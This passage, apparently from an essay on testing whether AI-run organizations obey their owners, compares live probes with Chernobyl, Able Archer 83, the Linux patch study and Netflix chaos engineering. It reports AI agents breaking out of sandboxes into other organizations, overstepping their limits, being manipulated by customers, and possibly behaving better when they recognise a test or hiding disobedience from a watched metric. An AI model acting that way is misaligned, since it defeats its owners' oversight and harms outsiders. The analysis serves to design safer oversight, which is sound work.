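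The wholesaler could borrow this design by having volunteers or paid staff play the supplier, with real email accounts and small real orders, in a separate copy of the business. They could complain, offer discounts and threaten legal action more convincingly than a simulator can. If this test detected as much disobedience as the improved sandbox considered earlier, and did no damage, the owners could spend about $12,600 on the volunteers or staff and still do as well as with a sandboxed probe followed by a live one.

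Andon Labs accepted more exposure with its vending machines, which sold more than $14,000 of real goods to over 500 people. Most of the machines were in offices where customers enjoyed fooling AI systems, and the agents at each location usually faced several attempts a day. Andon Labs welcomed these attempts as an easy source of safety tests, but concedes that they may make the setting less realistic. A wholesaler's suppliers, for example, rarely make repeated attempts to trick its buying agent.

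The agents made large mistakes that the company could reverse. During one "Happy Hour" promotion, an agent offered everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It estimated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 for $40 of revenue. It then asked Andon Labs for guidance, and the promotion's orders were cancelled before they could ruin the business. A customer persuaded another agent to look for advanced algorithms. That agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing them, but a human reviewer blocked it.

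Andon Labs used a second set of AI agents to read the agents' recent messages as they came in and report obvious misconduct. These monitors saw too little context to catch a long-running deception, so the company also periodically reviewed the full records with a more capable model. The wholesaler's owners could do the same in a live probe, using the fast monitor to watch for the abort condition and the slower review to look for purchases through resellers.

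At one location, two agents ran daily operations under a third that acted as chief executive. In months of work, Andon Labs saw neither of them overrule or sidestep a decision by the chief executive. This is mildly encouraging evidence that agents follow orders passed down a hierarchy. But the chief executive was itself an AI agent with the same business goals, so its decisions probably seldom conflicted with what the other two were already trying to do.

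### Rates and denominators

The British test has the clearest denominator, because the institute reviewed all 122 runs. But the runs were not independent. AISI found that one agent had left public messages and working accounts that later agents found and used, so the nine runs partly repeat a single event. If the runs had been independent, Mythos 5's true rate of overstepping under those conditions could plausibly be from 10% to 36%. The rate was also measured on a difficult hacking task, with the filters off and sometimes a faulty prompt.

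Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about 1 in 23,500, a rate some 1,900 times lower than the institute's. The two rates are not a fair comparison of safety, since all the institute's runs had an open connection, while Anthropic's total covers every run it searched because Claude might have got online. Anthropic does not say how many runs actually had a connection, and the owners would need that number as the denominator to judge the danger of a leaky sandbox.

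The number of companies involved is also a poor measure of how many separate failures occurred. Irregular says that its customers' disclosures concern the same underlying issue, which came from a single scenario, so the announcements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta do not describe independent failures. Anthropic, however, describes three different scenarios. The Record notes that Irregular has not published a total number of incidents.

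Testers can disclose only the incidents that someone notices. The two organizations that Anthropic was able to reach had not detected the break-ins, and Anthropic found them only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Testers who never searched their records have nothing to report, which lowers the known total. Publicity, however, makes incidents seem more common, because a test that attacks a stranger makes the news and thousands of uneventful ones do not. The owners cannot calculate how far these two biases offset each other.

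The deliberate live tests do not give a failure rate either. Shapira and colleagues say they aimed to show that serious failures exist, not to estimate how often they occur. Their researchers kept trying until something failed. Andon Labs describes frequent attempts to fool its agents but does not count the attempts or the successes.

To estimate how often a model tries to get out of their own sandbox, the owners will have to log every run, whether it had any route to the outside, each attempt to get out, and who or what stopped it. After 60 sealed runs without an attempt, they could put the rate of attempts below about 5% for that model and task, though runs that resemble each other would be weaker evidence.

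## Live tests in other fields

Nobody has run enough live tests of AI-run organizations to know how often they go wrong. Power stations, armies and software firms have tested working systems for decades, and the wholesaler's owners could learn from four of their tests. For each, the owners would want to know what the testers hoped to learn, which decision the result could change, how dangerous the testers thought it was, what happened, and whether a safer test would have told them as much.

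### A turbine test at Chernobyl

Even after a nuclear reactor shuts down, pumps have to keep water moving through its core. If the station loses its electricity supply, the pumps need another source of power until the emergency generators start. The designers of the Chernobyl reactors planned to use the turbine, which keeps spinning for a while after operators shut off its steam. On 26 April 1986, staff at unit 4 tested whether the slowing turbine could supply enough power.

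The engineers at Chernobyl had good reason to test whether a slowing turbine could power the emergency cooling for long enough. IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), an expert review usually called INSAG-7, reprints a Soviet commission's finding that unit 4 had entered service in December 1983 without this test, although its emergency cooling relied on the turbine. A 1982 test at unit 3 had shown that a slowing turbine could not meet the electrical requirements for long enough. Engineers tried again with improved equipment in 1984 and 1985, but the power still fell too fast in 1985, according to World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*. The 1986 test used new voltage regulators. If the power had again fallen too fast, the engineers would presumably have reworked the regulators or looked for a different source of emergency power.

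The testers saw little nuclear danger. According to the World Nuclear Association, they thought the test concerned the non-nuclear part of the plant, so they did not coordinate it properly with the staff responsible for reactor safety. Nuclear Engineering International describes one sensible precaution they took, which was to power four of the eight main pumps from elsewhere in the station so that they would keep running when the turbine slowed. The Soviet commission later rejected the idea that the test was purely electrical, because the test changed the power supply to essential systems and interfered with the reactor's protection. But the rules of the time did not require the plant's managers to ask the designers or the regulator for approval.

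The wholesaler's owners could make the same mistake by treating the supplier order as only a purchasing matter. The pause also affects contracts, customers' stock and perhaps the firm's credit, and the people who understand those risks may not work in purchasing.

The plan began to fail before the test started. On the afternoon of 25 April, the controller of the Kiev power grid asked for a delay, and the reactor ran at half power for about 11 hours. When the operators reduced power again, the output collapsed to 30 megawatts, far below the 700 they intended. They could raise it only to 200, and they went ahead at that level. To reach it, they had withdrawn almost all the control rods, which limit the reaction by absorbing neutrons. The reactor was now highly unstable. The IAEA experts complained that the staff "did not stop and think" but changed the test on the spot to fit the conditions.

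The operators should have stopped under the operating rules, which required the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the reactor core. By the time of the test there were eight. The operators probably did not know this, because the computer that worked out the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation and had become unreliable that night. A wholesaler that plans to abort its probe when stocks fall below three days' supply could likewise miss its limit if it receives stock figures only once a week.

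The test lasted 36 seconds, and no reading during it required the operators to step in. Then one of them pressed the emergency stop button, for reasons the commission could not establish. Because of a design fault, control rods that entered the core from their highest position at first strengthened the reaction in the lower part of the core. Power surged and destroyed the reactor. The IAEA experts say that nobody knows for certain what started the surge, but they think the rods were probably decisive. Engineers at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, had discovered the fault in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised changes, but never made them. Apparently many people believed that the conditions in which the fault mattered would never occur.

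So the emergency stop was probably the most dangerous step of the night. When the owners test their way of ending a probe, they should also consider how it would work in the conditions the probe will create. A bank block on all payments might cause a few late invoices on an ordinary day, but in the middle of a disobeyed order it could strand half-paid goods at a reseller's warehouse and stop the wages of the drivers who would have to collect those goods.

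A safer test probably would have answered the electrical question. *Emergency Protection of the Reactor*, a text about the accident, says that the test did not need the reactor at power. The staff could have shut the reactor down from a stable state and then measured the turbine as it slowed. Soviet experts explained that the plant kept the reactor running to have enough steam for another attempt if the first failed. The Soviet commission, however, saw nothing wrong with testing under realistic conditions, and thought the test programme and the plant's operating rules together gave enough guidance to do so safely. Even if the commission was right, keeping the reactor running made the test much more hazardous and added little information about the turbine.

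The first international report, in 1986, put most of the blame on the operators. The 1992 review shifted much of it to the reactor's design and found that some of the supposed violations had broken no rule. For example, no rule forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts, though the experts think one should have. Following the rules carefully would therefore not have been enough. The owners should write down the conditions their own probe needs, such as full stocks and a working login for the stand-in buyer, and postpone it if any are missing on the day.

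### NATO's rehearsal for nuclear war

Able Archer 83 was closer to a redirection probe, because it tested how an extreme order would pass through a large organization. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) describes how NATO's command posts acted out a scripted war with the Soviet Union and its allies from 7 to 11 November 1983. In the script, a Soviet invasion of West Germany led to nuclear strikes. According to a Czechoslovak intelligence report, the exercise was meant to practise consulting governments about the use of nuclear weapons, and to test both readiness down the chain of command and whether the command posts were ready to launch. Poor results would have given NATO a reason to change its procedures.

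The participants knew it was an exercise, so it could show whether an order would reach the right people in a usable form, but little about whether they would obey a real one. Similarly, owners who announce a drill to their agents learn about delays and lost messages, but little about whether the agents would obey a real order.

American officials recognized that Soviet observers might misread the exercise, so the National Security Council kept President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of it to signal that it was only a rehearsal. Their absence made the test safer but less realistic at the level where leaders would make the real decision.

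How Soviet observers interpreted the exercise is still in dispute. Soviet air bases in East Germany and Poland became more active, and some missile bases raised their alert level. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, later said that Moscow had feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. In 1984, American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war. A presidential advisory board disagreed in a 1990 review, saying that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". The National Security Archive, a research group that fought for 12 years to get the review published, calls the review the strongest evidence so far that the danger was real.

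Miles thinks there was no war scare. The Soviet computer project that supposedly raised the alarm was still at the research stage, and its developers did not finalize its list of warning signs until 1986. An East German military report shows detailed advance knowledge of the exercise's script, and a well-placed spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. The Soviet leadership's next two meetings dealt mainly with domestic matters. The alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached its nuclear phase, when frightened commanders would have had most reason to keep it going. But The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*, which summarizes the 1990 review, says the alert ended when the exercise did.

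Miles has the better evidence about the top leaders. Much of the evidence for a scare shows what Western officials believed about Soviet fears, while Miles uses documents and interviews from the Soviet side. But the KGB's archives remain closed to most scholars, and retired generals have reasons to deny that they panicked. The exercise was also not entirely routine, since documents that the National Security Archive (2013) published show at least four elements that earlier exercises lacked. It seems unlikely that Soviet leaders came close to attacking first, but it is much less clear how worried lower-ranking officers were.

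Nearly four decades after a test that caused no damage, historians still disagreed about whether it was a near miss. The owners may find their own test just as hard to judge. The wholesaler's supplier might take an unexplained pause as a sign that the firm is running out of money and quietly warn others to demand cash in advance. If the pause ends before anyone acts on the warning, the test will look harmless to the owners. They would have to ask the supplier afterwards to learn how close it came to doing harm.

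Leonard Perroots, a senior intelligence officer with the US Air Force in Europe who was outside the exercise, saw the Soviet alert and had American forces leave their readiness unchanged. His decision may also have reduced the danger, if there was any, but the exercise's planners could not have counted on it.

NATO had already chosen a fairly safe form of test, because the exercise involved command posts rather than the thousands of troops in other exercises that autumn. Much of the remaining danger was that outsiders might misunderstand what they were watching. The owners could reduce a similar danger by telling the firm's bank or credit insurer about the pause in advance, through a channel the agents cannot read.

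### Flawed code sent to Linux

The next case involved no physical danger. Linux is a free operating system that runs many of the world's servers and phones. Volunteers and paid engineers maintain its core, the kernel, and anyone can send them a change, called a patch. Researchers at the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether someone could slip security flaws into the kernel disguised as small fixes. Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* dates the flawed patches to August 2020. The researchers sent five patches in all from two accounts under false names, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*.

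The researchers seem to have thought of the hazard as bad code reaching users, and by that measure the test did no harm. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board found none of the flawed code in the main version of the kernel. But Das (2021), in *The Linux Kernel Team May Not Be Entirely Happy*, points out that the researchers had not consulted the maintainers or asked their permission. The maintainers took the test as a breach of trust.

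The damage came months later, in April 2021, when the university sent new patches from a separate project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, stopped accepting the university's work and called for a review of everything it had contributed. The board soon said that the new patches appeared to be honest, but by then the maintainers could no longer tell honest mistakes from planted ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, the board and its helpers had to review 435 of the university's contributions again, which works out to 87 for each patch in the experiment.

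The Linux Foundation demanded full disclosure and the withdrawal of the research paper. The researchers apologized, and the university's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) called the project "inappropriately designed". The record was still incomplete, and the university had to add four patches that a visiting student had sent from another address. According to *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, the Technical Advisory Board recommended that the university review patches internally before sending them, and planned to write a guide to good practice with researchers.

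The researchers learned little that could justify the trouble the test caused. They showed that the question deserved attention, but five patches are too few to show how well reviewers catch flaws across thousands of reviews. Even if reviewers had caught all five, and each was an independent test, the true share of flawed patches that slip through could still have been as high as 45%. The researchers also had no power to change how the maintainers reviewed code. Any benefit from the result went to the maintainers, who had not asked for the test and had to clean up after it first.

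The researchers could have made the test safer by asking the kernel's leaders for permission, keeping the individual reviewers unaware, and agreeing on someone to block the patches before release. The test would have been nearly as realistic, because the reviewers still would not have known about it. The researchers could also have studied patches that had introduced flaws by accident, and doing so would have put nobody at risk. Accidental flaws are easier to catch than disguised ones, so studying them would not have settled the question, but it could have shown whether an experiment was needed.

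Unlike the researchers, the wholesaler's owners have authority over the organization they are testing, but they have none over the supplier. Giving the supplier no reason for the pause is safer than inventing one, because if the supplier discovers the lie, it may check every later message from the firm, as the maintainers checked the 435 contributions.

### Netflix breaks its own servers

Some software firms regularly test their working systems. Netflix streams video from thousands of rented servers, any of which can fail. Around 2010 it built Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers in the working system during office hours, when engineers are there to respond. The practice grew into a method called chaos engineering, which Ali Basiri and other Netflix engineers described in the 2016 article *Chaos Engineering*.

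The engineers first choose a measure of whether the service is healthy. Netflix uses the number of videos that customers start each second, because it falls quickly when something important breaks. The engineers then state a hypothesis, for instance that customers will start as many videos as usual if the film recommendation system stops responding. They cause that fault, and if the number differs from usual, they have found a weakness to repair. By stating the hypothesis first, they decide in advance what would count as failure, much as the wholesaler's owners need to decide what counts as obeying.

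Netflix later automated these experiments. In *Automating Chaos Experiments in Production* (2019), Basiri and three colleagues describe a system that splits a small share of customers into two groups and introduces a fault for only one of them. If that group starts noticeably fewer videos than the other, the system ends the experiment and returns the affected customers to normal service.

The comparison group makes a small test informative. Suppose a fault affects 1% of customers and prevents half of them from starting a video. The total number of videos started would fall by only 0.5%, which ordinary variation would hide. But the affected customers would start 50% fewer videos than another 1% of customers without the fault, and that difference is easy to see. Engineers can therefore begin with very few customers and include more only after the service has handled the fault.

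Netflix rehearses the loss of an entire Amazon data region by moving all of that region's traffic elsewhere. In September 2015, a real fault disrupted many of Amazon's services in one region. Netflix reported a brief drop in availability there and credited the rehearsals with preventing anything worse. This is Netflix's own account, and nobody can know how the company would have fared without the rehearsals. Still, they were clearly useful because engineers could fix the problems they found before a real failure.

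Google's disaster exercises, which Kripa Krishnan described in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012), test people and procedures as well as machines. This makes them more relevant to an AI-run organization than tests that only disable a server.

Netflix could learn some of this from a separate test system, where engineers normally try changes first. But a copy rarely reproduces the real traffic or the way thousands of parts interact, so some weaknesses appear only in live use. Netflix's live test adds information for much the same reason the wholesaler's might, and it does far less harm, since a viewer typically just has to press "play" again.

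### What separated the useful tests from the harmful ones

| | Chernobyl | Able Archer 83 | Linux patches | Netflix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the harm | Four pumps on separate power | No troops, top leaders absent | Only five patches | Small share of customers |
| What stopping could undo | Nothing, and it probably made things worse | The exercise, but not Soviet fears | The patches, but not the mistrust | Nearly everything |
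| Who could act on the result | The plant and its designers | NATO | The maintainers, who had not asked for it | The engineers who ran it |
| Would a safer test have told as much? | Probably, with the reactor shut down | Unclear | Nearly, with the leaders' permission | Only in part |

Keeping a test small is not enough to prevent harm. The Linux study was tiny, but it made the maintainers doubt everything else the university had sent. Netflix's experiments stay small because a video that fails to start for one customer does not usually cause further problems. Before relying on a test's small size to limit harm, the owners should therefore ask what an outsider who noticed the test would do.

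Consent does not explain the difference either, because Netflix does not ask each customer before an experiment. But its customers lose little and gain when the service becomes more reliable, while the Linux maintainers got extra work and a result they had no part in planning.

The ability to stop early matters more. In the wholesaler example, suppose the owners can limit the damage from a disobedient organization to $150,000, rather than $300,000, by stopping a live probe early. Adding the probe after a sandbox pass would then gain them about $21,900 instead of $12,900. Stopping early may hide some disobedience, but the detection rate could fall from 90% to about 72% before the extra $9,000 gain disappeared.

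Chernobyl shows how such a gain can disappear. If the owners' way of stopping the organization had a 5% chance of itself causing $3,000,000 of damage, enough to close the firm, each use on a disobedient organization would cost an average of $150,000 and cancel the whole saving. An untested emergency stop may therefore have no value or do more harm than good.

### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

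Netflix can shut down the same kind of server every week without earlier shutdowns affecting how the servers respond, but AI agents that keep notes might recognize a repeated test and behave better during it.

Gradually enlarging a test also works less well here. If a service copes with a fault for 1% of its customers, that is fair evidence that it will cope at 2%, though heavier traffic can bring new problems. But a smaller redirection is less unwelcome to an AI-run organization, so passing the early stages is weak evidence that it will pass the last one. The owners can still enlarge a test in stages to limit the damage.

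The owners also can't easily set up a comparison group. Netflix can divide millions of customers into groups, but the wholesaler has only one purchasing department and perhaps one supplier it can safely drop. The owners could use a simulated copy that never receives the order as a rough comparison, though it would have all the limits of simulated suppliers.

The automatic stop is the hardest feature to copy because agents that know which figure the owners are watching might keep it from falling, whereas a server cannot disguise a fall in the number of videos. If the probe ends when stocks run low, the agents could keep stocks high by buying the supplier's goods through a reseller, which is the disobedience the probe is meant to detect. The owners should take the figure from a source the agents do not control, such as the bank's payment records, and keep the threshold out of any mail the agents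 can read.

Chernobyl provides little evidence about disobedience, because a reactor does not plan around its operators. It is better evidence about how testers deceive themselves. Able Archer and the Linux study are more useful for understanding reactions, because both involved people who interpreted what they saw and responded to it. But those people were outsiders or reviewers, and neither was a test of whether an organization would defy its owners.

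### Famous failures are a selected sample

These cases cannot show how often live tests go wrong. Chernobyl is famous because the reactor exploded, but few people have heard of the earlier turbine tests in 1982, 1984 and 1985, which ended without a disaster. NATO held a similar exercise every year, and Miles found that Soviet-bloc observers calmly watched the 1980 and 1981 versions, which nobody wrote books about. The Netflix case has the opposite bias. Its engineers had good reason to publish a method that worked, while firms whose experiments cut off their own customers have less reason to describe them.

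Choosing cases by how they ended also makes it harder to learn which features of a test lead to disaster. At Chernobyl, staff changed the test on the spot, but that case alone is not enough to establish whether such changes cause disasters. If staff change the plan in half of all live tests, and disasters are no more common in that half, a change of plan doesn't help the owners predict a disaster. Finding out would require a study of tests chosen without regard to how they ended.

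The cases are stronger evidence of how harm can happen than of how likely it is. Engineers have traced in detail how a faulty emergency stop could turn an unstable reactor into a disaster, and that mechanism is worth checking for even if it is rare. The owners can therefore use the failures as a list of things to inspect before a probe, and base their estimate of the hazard on their own contracts, stocks and systems.

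A better sample may eventually come from banking. The EU requires live tests of banks on a schedule, whether or not anyone expects trouble. If regulators published anonymous results, including those from uneventful tests and tests that someone had to stop, owners in other fields could see how often a planned live test does real damage.
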